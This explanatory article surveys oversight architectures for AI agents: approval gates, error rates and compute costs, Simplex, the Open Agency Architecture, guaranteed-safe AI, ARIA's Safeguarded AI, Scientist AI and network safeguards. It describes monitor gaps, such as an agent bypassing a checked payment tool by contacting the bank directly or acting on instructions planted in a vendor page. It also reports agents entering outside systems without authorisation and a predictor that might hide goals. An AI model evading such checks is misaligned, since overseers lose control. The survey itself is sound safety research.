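# Architectures for human oversight of capable AI systems and their computational cost

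## The parts of an oversight architecture and what they cost

An oversight architecture is an arrangement of checks around a capable AI system. It lets the system's requests, answers or actions through only if a person, a rule or another model has cleared them and someone with legitimate authority backs them. Much of the current work concerns AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a browser, a database or a payment service to change things in the world.

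People supervised automatic machinery long before language models existed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, it meant a user who must prevent unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, a person who must authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, a source of feedback for further training. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the overseers must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output and override it.

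Oversight became a pressing issue in 2026, as companies left large numbers of agents working for hours on tasks where nobody reads each step. Anthropic's announcement about its coding agent, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, presents automatic approval partly as a way to let a model run for hours on a large task. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that, during testing, their agents had entered outside organisations' computer systems without authorisation. Agents work fast enough that reviewing their logs the next morning is too late to prevent such intrusions.

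### One payment through a gate

A gate is a point where a person, rule or model checks a request, answer or action before it takes effect, then allows it, blocks it or sends it for further review.

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent in its accounts department. The finance manager tells the agent to pay a supplier's invoice for €18,400. The manager is the agent's principal, the person on whose authority it acts. The agent opens the invoice, finds the matching purchase order and prepares a call to the bank's payment tool, with a payee, an amount and an account number. But the account number on the invoice differs from the one in the company's supplier file. The supplier may have changed banks, or someone may have forged the invoice.

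The gate sits between the agent and the payment tool. It receives the proposed payment and its context: who gave the instruction, what the agent has done so far, and where it found the account number. Here it needs only a simple rule that sends any payment to an account not on file to a person. Escalation means sending a doubtful case from a check that uses little compute to one that uses more, or to a person. A clerk calls the supplier on the phone number on file, then releases or cancels the payment. Either way, the gate outputs a record of the proposed payment, the verdict, the reason, the clerk's name and the time.

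*AgentTrust* (2026) puts the same thing formally. A gate is a function

(h, a) → (v, r, c, e)

where h is the history so far and a is the proposed action, which the paper describes by seven fields, including the type of action, the tool and its parameters. The output is a verdict v, a risk level r on a five-step scale from none to critical, a confidence c between 0 and 1, and an explanation e that a person can read. The verdict is one of allow, warn, block and review. Allow and warn both let the action run, so a warning leaves a trace and stops nothing.

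The history behind an action matters as much as the action itself. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, imagine a procurement agent that may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees and places forty bad ones because it followed an instruction on a vendor's catalogue page. A check on permissions alone would stop none of these orders, since the agent's identity, role and data access are all valid. Their gate therefore also receives the origin of the instruction, the value of the action, whether it can be reversed, and how much the agent has already spent in the session. For the invoice, the most revealing item is the origin, because the new account number came from the document and the finance manager never mentioned it.

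Designers disagree about what should happen after an action is blocked. *Sapien* (2026) returns the refusal to the agent so that it can correct itself, arguing that escalation shifts the burden of enforcement onto the user. This works well when the agent has misread a figure, but it helps less with the changed account number, because the agent can't tell from its files which number is right.

A gate can also break down. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) specifies a gateway server between the agent and all its tools, and requires tool calls to fail when the gateway is unavailable. No call then goes through unchecked, but the company pays no invoices until someone repairs the server.

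### Where a gate can stand

The payment call is only one of the places where the company, or the developer of the model, could put a check.

| Place | What the gate can examine | In the invoice case | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Who is asking, and for what | Whether the finance manager may order this payment | Anything the agent reads later, including the new account number |
| Plan | The intended steps, before the agent takes any | "Match the invoice to the order, then pay" looks sound | The actual figures |
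| Tool call | The exact action and its parameters | Payee, amount and account number | Actions that reach the bank by another route |
| Answer | The agent's message to its user | Whether the report of the payment is true and discloses nothing confidential | The payment, which has already gone |
| Release of the model | Test results for the model as a whole | Whether the developer should offer the model for such work at all | Everything particular to this invoice |

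A check on the tool call has the most exact information about the coming action, but it covers only calls that pass through it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review of such checks, points out that a monitor inside the agent's software may not observe every path by which an action can run. If the agent writes a small program that contacts the bank directly, it bypasses the payment tool and the check on it. Controls at the resource itself, here the bank's server, cover that path. Their precision depends on how well the company's policy ("pay only suppliers on file") can be expressed in terms of the requests the server receives.

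No organisation can carefully check every step an agent takes, so the usual advice is to concentrate on irreversible actions. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for information technology and media, recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and Fintech News Singapore gives payments as the framework's example. Under that advice, an agent could read invoices and match orders on its own and would need human approval only for the payment.

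### The task layer and the oversight layer

A gate needs people and rules around it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes these in a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. The framework separates a task layer, the people and machines doing the work, from an oversight layer, the people and machines that watch the task layer and can intervene. Each layer has a task, technology, people and an organisation.

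Their worked example is an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. The task layer contains the tool, the radiologists who act on its flags and the hospital's clinical protocols. The oversight layer contains software that records diagnoses for audit, a senior radiologist, the clinical safety officers who watch for declining accuracy, and the time the hospital sets aside for review. In the accounts department, the agent and the finance manager belong to the task layer, while the gate's software, the clerk and the rules on who may release a payment belong to the oversight layer.

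The overseer then works in a loop, monitoring the task layer, assessing the risk, and deciding whether to intervene. Gaube and colleagues call for this loop on at least three levels. Real-time oversight deals with a single output, as when the clerk stops one payment. Systemic oversight deals with patterns, as when an engineer finds after a month that the agent misreads invoices in foreign currencies and corrects the system. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts.

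The framework is useful mainly because it prompts its users to ask what an overseer needs to do the job. For the clerk to catch a forged invoice, the screen must show both account numbers, the clerk must notice that they differ and know what a changed account can mean, and the company must have given the clerk the power to hold a payment. If any of these is missing, the gate provides no oversight. Gaube and colleagues tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. These were exercises on paper, so they show that the framework is usable but not how much harm it prevents.

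One person can hold a role in both layers. This is common with agents, where the user who set the task is also prompted to approve its steps.

### People in, on and over the loop

Three phrases describe how a person relates to the agent's decisions. A human in the loop approves each decision, as when a clerk must release every payment before it goes out. A human on the loop watches and intervenes. In this case, payments go out automatically after an hour unless the clerk stops them. A human over the loop sets goals and reviews results, as when a finance director sets a limit of €20,000 per payment and reads a monthly summary.

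According to Darapaneni and colleagues, requiring human approval of each decision is the strongest form of oversight but also the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume rises. Monitoring the system as it runs depends on human vigilance, which declines over time. Reviewing results afterward scales well but catches individual harms late. They suggest combining the three according to the stakes, with approval above a certain value and lighter supervision below it. They consider it impossible for humans to approve every action of an agent on a long task.

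*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that having a person "in" the loop differs in kind, rather than degree, from having one "on" the loop. The test is what happens when the person does nothing. A person is in the loop if a payment waits for their approval, and on the loop if it goes out unless they veto it. The paper reserves the word "gate" for required human approval and calls the veto a "switch", although a rule or a model can occupy either position.

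Baum and Laux's more contentious claim is that approval in the loop does not amount to human oversight. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the process and able to intervene to reduce risk substantially. A clerk who clicks "approve" three hundred times a day may be neither. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) also holds that approval given as a matter of routine provides no oversight. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, so a clerk who really examines the payments can oversee as well as approve them. Their criticism applies to organisations that count every signature as oversight.

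In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight differently. They call a measure "control" if it works at the operational level, in advance or in real time, and "oversight" if it is a matter of governance or comes after the event. By that usage, the payment gate is control and the monthly review is oversight. More importantly, they insist that some systems run too fast for anyone to intervene, and that others produce work whose consequences nobody can judge on the spot. Their example is a language model's changes to complex software, whose effects even the software's own developers often do not understand. In such cases a person at the gate adds little, and the protection has to come from limits and tests that people set beforehand.

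### Two ways for a gate to be wrong

A gate's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless actions it stops. If an automatic check holds a harmless payment for a clerk, that counts as a false block by the check, even if the clerk releases the payment minutes later.

Suppose the company's agents propose 10,000 actions in a week, 20 of them dangerous, and the gate has a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 1%. It catches 18 of the dangerous actions and misses 2. It also stops about 100 of the 9,980 harmless ones. The clerk therefore receives about 118 cases, of which 18, or 15%, are dangerous. At five minutes each, they take about ten hours to review. If the company grows to 100,000 actions a week, with the same error rates and the same share of dangerous actions, the review takes nearly a hundred hours.

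False blocks are a bigger problem in long tasks. With a false-block rate of 1% per step, an agent that takes 200 harmless steps has an 87% chance of being stopped at least once, if the errors are independent. If it is left running overnight, it will probably stop and wait until someone answers in the morning.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence warrants intervention. If the company requires less evidence before a stop, it catches more forgeries but also holds up more honest suppliers. Better cues, such as a comparison with the supplier file, can help it catch more forgeries while holding up fewer honest suppliers.

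The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports, from Anthropic's own benchmarks, that the automatic gate in Claude Code had a false-block rate of 0.4% on real traffic and a miss rate of 17% on real "overeager" actions. gu-log (2026), also a secondhand source, gives the sample sizes as 10,000 tool calls and 52 overeager actions. The gate therefore blocked about 40 harmless calls and missed about nine overeager actions. A sample of 52 is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere between about 9% and 30%. The figures also don't show how many dangerous actions get through in a week, because that depends on how often agents attempt them.

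### Four kinds of cost

Compute overhead is the extra computing that a check needs, as a percentage of what the system uses without it. Measured overheads vary widely with the design. A rule that compares two account numbers needs almost no extra computing. A second model that rereads the agent's whole history before every call needs a great deal, and its overhead grows as the task goes on. Unless it can reuse its earlier processing, it reads 55 steps' worth of text over 10 equal steps and 5,050 over 100.

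Checks cause delay because the action has to wait for the verdict. A two-second check is unnoticeable on one payment, but adds more than half an hour over a thousand calls made in sequence. A human check takes as long as the reviewer needs to get to the case, which may be a weekend.

People spend time both reviewing cases and maintaining the gate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a default under which the agent asked before running a command or changing a file. This led to approval fatigue, and people stopped paying close attention to what they approved. A sandbox, a closed environment in which the agent can do little damage, avoids these approvals but needs new configuration for each new capability. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at Nuro, a developer of self-driving technology, describes the company's search for a middle way. In one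 prototype, a small model approved about 90% of actions as routine and sent sensitive ones to a person. At that rate, 10,000 actions would still produce about a thousand messages for someone to read.

Blocked useful work is the hardest drawback of oversight to see because it consists of things that did not happen, such as a payment that did not reach a supplier on time or a task that the agent abandoned after a refusal. Anthropic says that business customers who use its automatic gate submit about 25% more code changes. Anthropic sells the product, and the keenest users may have adopted the gate first, but the figure suggests that constant approval requests prevent a fair amount of work.

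A designer can often lower one of these costs only by raising another. For example, *Sapien* returns refusals to the agent, which saves human time but uses more computing because the agent tries again. If the policy is too strict for the task, the agent keeps trying and nobody learns that the task is still unfinished.

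## Designs that separate planning, checking and acting

In the invoice example, the agent chose a payee and a clerk decided whether to pay. Accountants have long insisted on this division, so the employee who enters an invoice may not also release the payment. Several proposals apply the same rule to a whole AI system. One component makes a plan, another checks it and a third carries it out, and the planner cannot approve or execute its own plan.

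Separating planning from checking matters because a planner that reviews itself is likely to repeat its mistake. If the agent mistook a forged account number for a genuine one when it planned the payment, it will probably do so again when asked whether the payment is safe. A separate checker helps only if it uses different information or a different method. Some proposals use a short formula as the check, while others use a mathematical proof or an estimate of the probability of harm.

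### The Simplex architecture

The engineering precedent is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Simplex lets engineers run new, high-performance control software that nobody can verify completely by adding a verified backup controller and a monitor, both simpler than the new software. The new software normally controls the machine. The monitor switches to the backup before the machine leaves the region from which the backup can still recover it. Sha's best-known example is the Boeing 777, whose flight computers carried control laws derived from the older Boeing 747 as a backup to the new ones.

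Consider a warehouse trolley driving towards a wall. It is d metres away, moves at v metres per second and can brake at b metres per second squared, so it needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. The simple controller does nothing but brake, and it can save the trolley whenever

v²/(2b) ≤ d.

Suppose the trolley is 6 metres from the wall, moves at 4 metres per second, and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 4 metres to stop, so it is safe for now. But the monitor checks only twice a second. If the complex controller accelerates the trolley at 1 metre per second squared until the next check, the trolley will then be 3.9 metres from the wall and need 5.1 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to apply the brakes now.

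The complex controller can be a neural network of any size because the safety argument does not depend on it. The argument does depend on the value of b, which will be too high if the floor is wet. It also requires an action that is always safe, which AI agents often lack. An accounts agent can withhold a payment, but an agent that has moved half of a company's customer records to a new database cannot make things safe by stopping.

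### The Open Agency Architecture

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as davidad, proposed a far more ambitious separation in 2022. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* separates three activities: learning about the world and what people want, planning, and acting in real time. He points to MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and plans its moves within that model. He wanted a system, with infrastructure on a planetary scale, that could help humanity through the period in which advanced AI might cause a catastrophe.

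1. People agree on what is open to negotiation. Representatives of households, hospitals and power companies meet, and an agenda-setting system helps them list the outcomes they are willing to trade against each other, such as lower prices against a higher risk of blackouts.
2. AI services build a model of the grid in a formal language. People review it much as programmers review code, and a version-control system records who has accepted which part. Some of the services look for events that the model allows but that an engineer would find very surprising, because these may reveal errors in the model.
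3. Other AI services help the representatives express their wishes in the language of the model, for example "no hospital loses power for more than ten seconds". Some of them look for outcomes that satisfy the wishes as written but that people would hate, such as supplying the hospital by cutting off the town around it.
4. A planner searches for policies inside the model by trial and error. A verified simulator looks for ways in which each policy could fail.
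5. A bargaining program works out what each policy would give each party. It selects one that nobody could improve for one party without making it worse for another.
6. The representatives read reports on this policy and on what will happen without it, and vote on whether to deploy it. They could also hear two AI systems argue for and against it, a method known as debate.
7. Only now does anything act on the grid. The approved policy makes the broad decisions and hands detailed jobs to systems with a narrow task and a short time limit.

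The check in step 4 is stricter than an ordinary simulation. davidad wants a whole set of models, wide enough to contain something close to the truth. For a set M of models and a tolerated risk ε, a policy π passes only if

max P_m(harm | π) ≤ ε, taken over all models m in M.

If three models estimate the risk of a national blackout at 0.2%, 0.3% and 2%, and the limit is 1%, the policy fails, even though the average is about 0.8%. A bad policy can therefore pass only if every model's estimate is within the limit.

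One commenter on the post pointed out that this set must be wide enough to include a model that exposes each bad plan, but narrow enough to let some useful plans pass. The commenter added that if this is possible, a small example should show it, and davidad reportedly agreed. The commenter also noted that a planner able to find such a policy would put the theorem under adversarial pressure, since a powerful search will find any gaps in the specification.

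davidad lists the assumptions behind the plan. People must be able to understand a sufficiently accurate model, a list of understandable conditions must be enough to rule out catastrophe, and checking must become feasible soon enough for developers to prefer this route. He expects that if any of these fails, it will fail before deployment, so that the attempt would be a flop rather than a catastrophe. That is plausible for a proof nobody can find or a model nobody can build. It is less convincing for a model that everyone has reviewed and accepted but that contains an error, because nothing would then stop the deployment.

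In *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues against building AI that could replace people. Its chapter *Engineering the future* recommends composite systems, in which AI components and ordinary software work together in ways that people can monitor. Some components may be black boxes, but none comes close to general human-level ability on its own. Aguirre cites the Open Agency Architecture and Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, in which advanced AI consists of many specialised services. He accepts that such systems may take more engineering than a single large neural network, but suggests that limits on computing power would make them more practical.

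### World model, specification and verifier

Aguirre also explains what he means by a guarantee: a number for the probability of something happening, and a reason to believe that number. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out how a developer could obtain both. Their system needs three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world;
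- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which shows how far the AI system satisfies the specification within the world model, and produces evidence that others can audit.

The guarantee can vary in strength. For the grid, the strongest would be a proof that no permitted sequence of actions ever overloads a line. A weaker one would be a proven upper limit on the probability of an overload, say 1 in 10,000 per day. An even weaker one would be an estimate of such a limit that becomes more accurate as the verifier uses more computing power.

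Without a world model, a verifier can check only the system's inputs and outputs. For the invoice, it could confirm that the account number matches the supplier file, but not that the supplier will receive the money, because that depends on what happens at the bank.

Dalrymple and colleagues want such guarantees because they think testing cannot give enough confidence in powerful systems. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This evidence is fairly weak, because a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of passing the test. The result also holds only under the same conditions, and other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

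Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building world models by how trustworthy the results are. A black-box simulator trained on data ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, as do models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. One system can combine different kinds, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

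The specification is often harder to write. Engineers routinely write mathematical specifications for automatic controllers, and a rule such as "the drone stays inside this area" is easy to express this way. "The chatbot never gives harmful advice" is hard to express mathematically because whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A narrower specification may be enough for a particular job. In automated drug research, for example, it could limit the toxicity of proposed molecules.

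As in Simplex, the safety argument does not depend on how the main AI system works. The system can be an uninterpretable network, provided the verifier can establish that its outputs satisfy the specification.

### Safeguarded AI from 2024 to 2026

Dalrymple took these ideas to the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder that has committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could run parts of the economy, such as energy grids or supply chains, under mathematical safety guarantees. Its political goal was to use this success to help build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" made up of a world model, a specification and a verifier.

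ARIA has since changed course twice. In November 2025 it cancelled a phase that would have paid a team to train specialised AI for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models had improved faster than he expected, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA then dropped the second round of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, this was because the demonstrations were meant to offer a safer way of deploying AI than a general chat service, on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which proved false.

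Nora Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as programme director. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. She has moved £18 million from the cancelled phase into tools for modelling and proof, and wants to use these tools to make society more resilient, beginning with secure software. The programme ends in late 2027. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed some theory projects as closed and others as active, with funding still open for cybersecurity work.

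ARIA therefore still funds the parts of a gatekeeper, but no longer relies on governments and developers to put one in front of every powerful model. Ammann's plan for physical systems includes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, as Simplex does. The team would have to certify the behaviour of all three together.

### Scientist AI as a guardrail

Nobody has a formal specification of harm for most of what office agents do. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has proposed a gate that doesn't need one. His Scientist AI, which he introduced in 2025, answers questions in ordinary language and gives a probability instead of the proof the gatekeeper would require. He is developing it at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal.

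*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which software first rewrites the training text to separate facts from claims. "The supplier has changed banks" becomes "an email of 3 March claims that the supplier has changed banks", which leaves open whether the supplier did so. Training then produces a model, the Predictor, that estimates how likely a statement is to be true given the evidence. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this with a language model, which initially learns to predict which words come next. Finally, ordinary program code queries the Predictor and controls what is released.

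Bengio and colleagues also rule out training the Predictor with any reward, ranking or selection that depends on what happens after it gives an answer. If LawZero rewarded it whenever companies did well after taking its advice, training could favour a Predictor that steers companies towards certain decisions over one that reports the odds honestly.

As a guardrail, the Predictor estimates the probability of harm twice, once if the action goes ahead and once if the system holds it back. The program code converts both into log-odds,

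L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

and blocks the action if L(p_act) − L(p_hold) exceeds a threshold α.

In the invoice example, harm means that the company loses money to fraud this month. Suppose the Predictor estimates the probability of harm at 4% if the agent pays and 0.1% if the payment stays on hold, since other frauds are still possible. The log-odds are −3.18 and −6.91, a difference of 3.73. With α set at 2, the guardrail blocks the payment. The clerk then calls the supplier and confirms the new account, which lowers the estimate for paying to 0.3%. The difference is now 1.10, so the guardrail allows the payment.

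The rule measures how much an action multiplies the odds of harm, so the added risk it allows depends heavily on the starting risk. A threshold of 2 lets the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4. If the risk of harm were already 10%, an action that raised it to 40% would pass, with a difference of 1.79, although it adds far more risk than the payment that the guardrail blocked. A company using this rule for its agents would probably want an absolute limit as well.

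A guardrail of this kind is worth little if the Predictor itself has hidden goals and understates harm when that serves them. The main result of the 2026 paper is a limit on the chance that training produces such a Predictor:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

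Those two values are only an illustration. The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the safety case depends on the arguments that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is limited because training never rewards such errors. Both arguments are reasonable, but R is very hard to measure. Researchers cannot estimate it by drawing networks at random, because almost none would predict well enough to matter.

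The result also does not cover honest mistakes from too little data or computing, so an estimate of 0.3% may still be wrong. It excludes deliberate misuse, manipulated inputs such as a forged invoice, and agents built on top of the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for rewriting the training text but no finished algorithm.

LawZero announced the paper in July 2026. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. Iulian Serban, who leads LawZero's research and development, considers Scientist AI the ideal solution for monitoring frontier systems and blocking their harmful actions.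 Experiments would have to measure how often it misses harmful actions and how often it blocks harmless ones.

### Where the computing goes

A proof usually takes much more computing to find than to check. For the trolley, let

B = v²/(2b) − d.

The function B, which engineers call a barrier certificate, proves that the brakes will prevent a collision. B is at most 0 whenever the brakes take over, braking never increases it, and it is above 0 whenever the trolley hits the wall at speed. Anyone can check these three facts in a few lines, but someone must first find B.

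Nobody could guess a certificate for a power grid controlled by a neural network, so Ammann's plan is to have AI systems search for certificates and a small, trusted program check them. A bad searcher can waste computation, but it cannot get a false proof accepted unless the checker has a fault. davidad set the same requirement for the Open Agency Architecture, where AI shortcuts may affect how much computation a check takes but never its result.

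Checking can also take a lot of computation. A verifier that tried ten values for each variable would have to examine a thousand combinations for three variables and a trillion for twelve. Better methods discard large groups of combinations at once, but some problems still take too long to check. If the verifier runs out of time, the gate has to block the action even though it hasn't been shown to be dangerous, so one effect of limited computing is that some safe actions are blocked.

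The designs also differ in when they use their computing.

| Design | Before deployment | At each action |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Verify the simple controller and find the region it can recover from | Evaluate a short formula |
| Open Agency Architecture | Build and review the models, search for a policy, check it against the worst case | Estimate the current state and run the approved policy |
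| Guaranteed Safe AI, if it checks each output separately | Build the world model and the specification | Find a proof for this output and check it |
| Scientist AI | Rewrite the training text and train the Predictor | Estimate the risk of harm with and without the action |

When the same policy runs a million times, the work done before deployment adds little computation per action. Office agents rarely repeat their actions that exactly, so a gate for them must do more of its work anew for each action.

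The world model may well require more computation than any other part. Dalrymple and colleagues note that finding the exact probabilities of all the models that fit the data is usually infeasible, and that deriving models from physics would involve "immense computational complexity". Some approximations require less computation, and they improve when given more.

Scientist AI can answer in a fast mode, which uses the neural network's direct estimate, or a slow mode, which averages over sampled explanations. Suppose the slow mode samples 50 explanations, each containing ten statements, and the Predictor evaluates every statement. Judging a single payment would then take 1,000 evaluations, 500 for paying the invoice and 500 for holding it. The agent may have needed far less computation to prepare the payment. A company could keep the slow mode for irreversible actions, but then the fast estimates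 would have to be reliable for everything else.

These designs also change what people spend their time on. A clerk no longer reads every payment, but somebody has to read the model and the specification, and an error in either one affects every action that depends on it. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in these documents, and ARIA funds tools that help people audit them by looking for hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

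### When the model is wrong

The main objection to all these designs is that a proof about a model guarantees nothing where the model is wrong. On a wet floor, the trolley may brake at only 1 metre per second squared. It then needs 8 metres to stop from 4 metres per second, so it hits a wall 6 metres away even though the proof is correct. For a grid, a company or a whole society, the model will be wrong in many more places, including some that nobody thought to examine.

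Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a good world model includes its own uncertainty. They give a simple case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe within the model stays safe for n steps in the real world with probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 1 in 1,000, the formula gives about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. Reaching 99% over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 1 in 100,000. The formula can be used to work out how accurate a model must be for long tasks, but the value of ε has to come from testing the model against the world. That testing has the same limits that led Dalrymple and colleagues to look beyond testing.

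They also argue that an AI system could carry out a complicated, dangerous plan only if the world were predictable enough to plan in, in which case an accurate world model must be possible. This argument applies better to deliberate plans than to accidents, which require no accurate planning. People also might not be able to understand such a model. And a safety proof has to cover every path the system might take, whereas a harmful plan requires predicting events along only one path.

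Their most persuasive reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. An engineer can read "the trolley brakes at 2 metres per second squared" and check whether that holds on a wet floor. If the gate is a trained neural network, the same assumption may be encoded somewhere in millions of parameters, where an engineer can't easily find it.

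No readable model predicts human behaviour well, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a range of possible behaviours and requiring the plan to be safe for all of them. A wider range makes the proof depend less on predicting people, but it also rules out a larger number of useful plans. For example, a grid controller that had to allow for every household switching on every appliance at once would need an enormous reserve of power.

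A monitor can also compare the model with events as they happen. In Ammann's plan, the system warns its operators if observations no longer fit the model. This would detect the wet floor if the trolley had braked earlier on the same surface, but the warning would come too late if the first hard braking were the one that mattered.

Scientist AI has a similar weakness. Its safety argument compares the Predictor with the best estimate that the data and the starting assumptions allow. If the data contain too little about a hazard, even a Predictor that matches that estimate will underestimate the hazard.

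### What exists so far

Engineers have built and used the narrowest versions of these designs. Aircraft have flown with a simpler controller as a backup, and companies have used proofs to verify small but important pieces of software. Ammann cites a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which testers mounted sustained attacks on real machines, including a manned helicopter. The verified components, such as the operating-system core seL4, withstood the attacks. The effort of writing such proofs has historically grown steeply with the size of the system.

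AI may reduce that effort. In October 2026, CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* reported Harmonic's claim that its model Aristotle can now verify software written in C and chip designs written in Verilog. A fusion laboratory said that Aristotle recreated some of its reactor's control software in four hours from a single research paper and a short prompt. That would save a lot of programming time, but how much safety it adds depends on whether the properties that Aristotle proves are the ones the reactor needs.

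World models exist for limited domains such as flight control and epidemics. Within Safeguarded AI, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. This is useful groundwork, but modelling even one part of one industry took a lot of human effort.

The parts that a general-purpose agent would need remain largely unbuilt. They include a world model that covers open-ended work, a formal specification of harm and the finished method for rewriting Scientist AI's training text. The Open Agency Architecture never went beyond a draft as a complete system, and davidad himself has marked it as largely outdated.

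Simpler external checkers are easier to build, but there can be little evidence that they work. *The Sentinel System* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes a separate system that reviews an AI model's proposed actions and allows, modifies or blocks them. It adds up risk over a sequence of actions, which makes sense because one transfer of €1,900 to a new account may be routine, while ten in an hour warrant checking with the bank. The abstract claims that in controlled tests this detected gradual escalation that single-step checks had missed, but it gives no miss rate, false-block rate or compute overhead.

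## Networks of AI agents with guarded boundaries

The gatekeeper and the Scientist AI guardrail each guard one AI system. But agents also pass work to other agents, some of which belong to other companies. The accounts agent might pay one outside agent to read a scanned invoice and another to look up the supplier's credit record. A gate at the bank can still check the payment, but nobody sees the whole job. Some researchers therefore want to build much of the oversight into the rules and borders of the network the agents share.

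### From separate services to a patchwork

Comprehensive AI Services, which Aguirre cites in his case for composite systems, is an early version of this idea. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) summarises Eric Drexler's 2019 argument that superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from many coordinated services, each with a bounded task, than from one agent that does everything. For example, a service that reads invoices takes in an image and returns text. It needs no access to the bank, and the company can put a gate where the text passes to the next service.

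But a network of bounded services can have abilities that none of them has alone. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the example of a financial report. One agent divides up the job, asking a second agent to find market news and company filings, a third to extract revenue and income from the filings, and a fourth to analyse the trends by running code. The first agent then combines the results into a summary.

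Tomašev and colleagues' "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in a network of agents that individually fall short of it. AGI here means a system that can perform any task people routinely perform. They worry more about a network that becomes generally capable without anyone planning or noticing it than about AGI that developers deliberately build from modules, because those developers can add safeguards as they go.

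Tomašev and colleagues base their main argument on economics. For most tasks, the most capable model costs more than its extra ability is worth, so companies buy cheaper specialists. Common communication standards then make it easy for agents to find one another and delegate tasks. General ability could emerge across the group slowly, or suddenly when someone introduces better software for assigning tasks. To detect it, they suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems, across many fields, that no member can solve alone.

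The case for general ability arising first in a patchwork of agents, rather than in a single system, has weakened. It rested partly on the limits of individual agents. In the paper, most models had a time horizon (the length of software task they can complete) of under three hours. By spring 2026, the evaluation organisation METR had measured at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Rules between agents would still be needed if a single system reached general ability first, because such systems would also trade and delegate.

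### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence for such a network.

Market design controls how agents deal with each other. An agent registers a role, such as data analyst, and can reach only the tools and databases that the role requires. For high-stakes work, its owner may have to put up a deposit, which the owner loses if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence. Program code releases payment only after checking the result against the contract. Code cannot judge the quality of some work, such as a market analysis, so another AI model has to judge it. Circuit breakers, an idea from stock exchanges, respond to warning signs such as a sudden jump in transactions. They might first slow down a few agents, and in the worst case they pause all non-essential activity.

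Agents must meet baseline safety requirements before they can enter the market. Each must meet minimum standards of resistance to manipulated inputs, and authorised people must be able to stop it. Stopping an agent is harder in a network than in a single program. If someone halts the accounts agent, the outside agent it hired may carry on with the credit check, so the market must also track delegated work. Each agent also runs in its own sandbox and can deal with the market only after local safety checks succeed.

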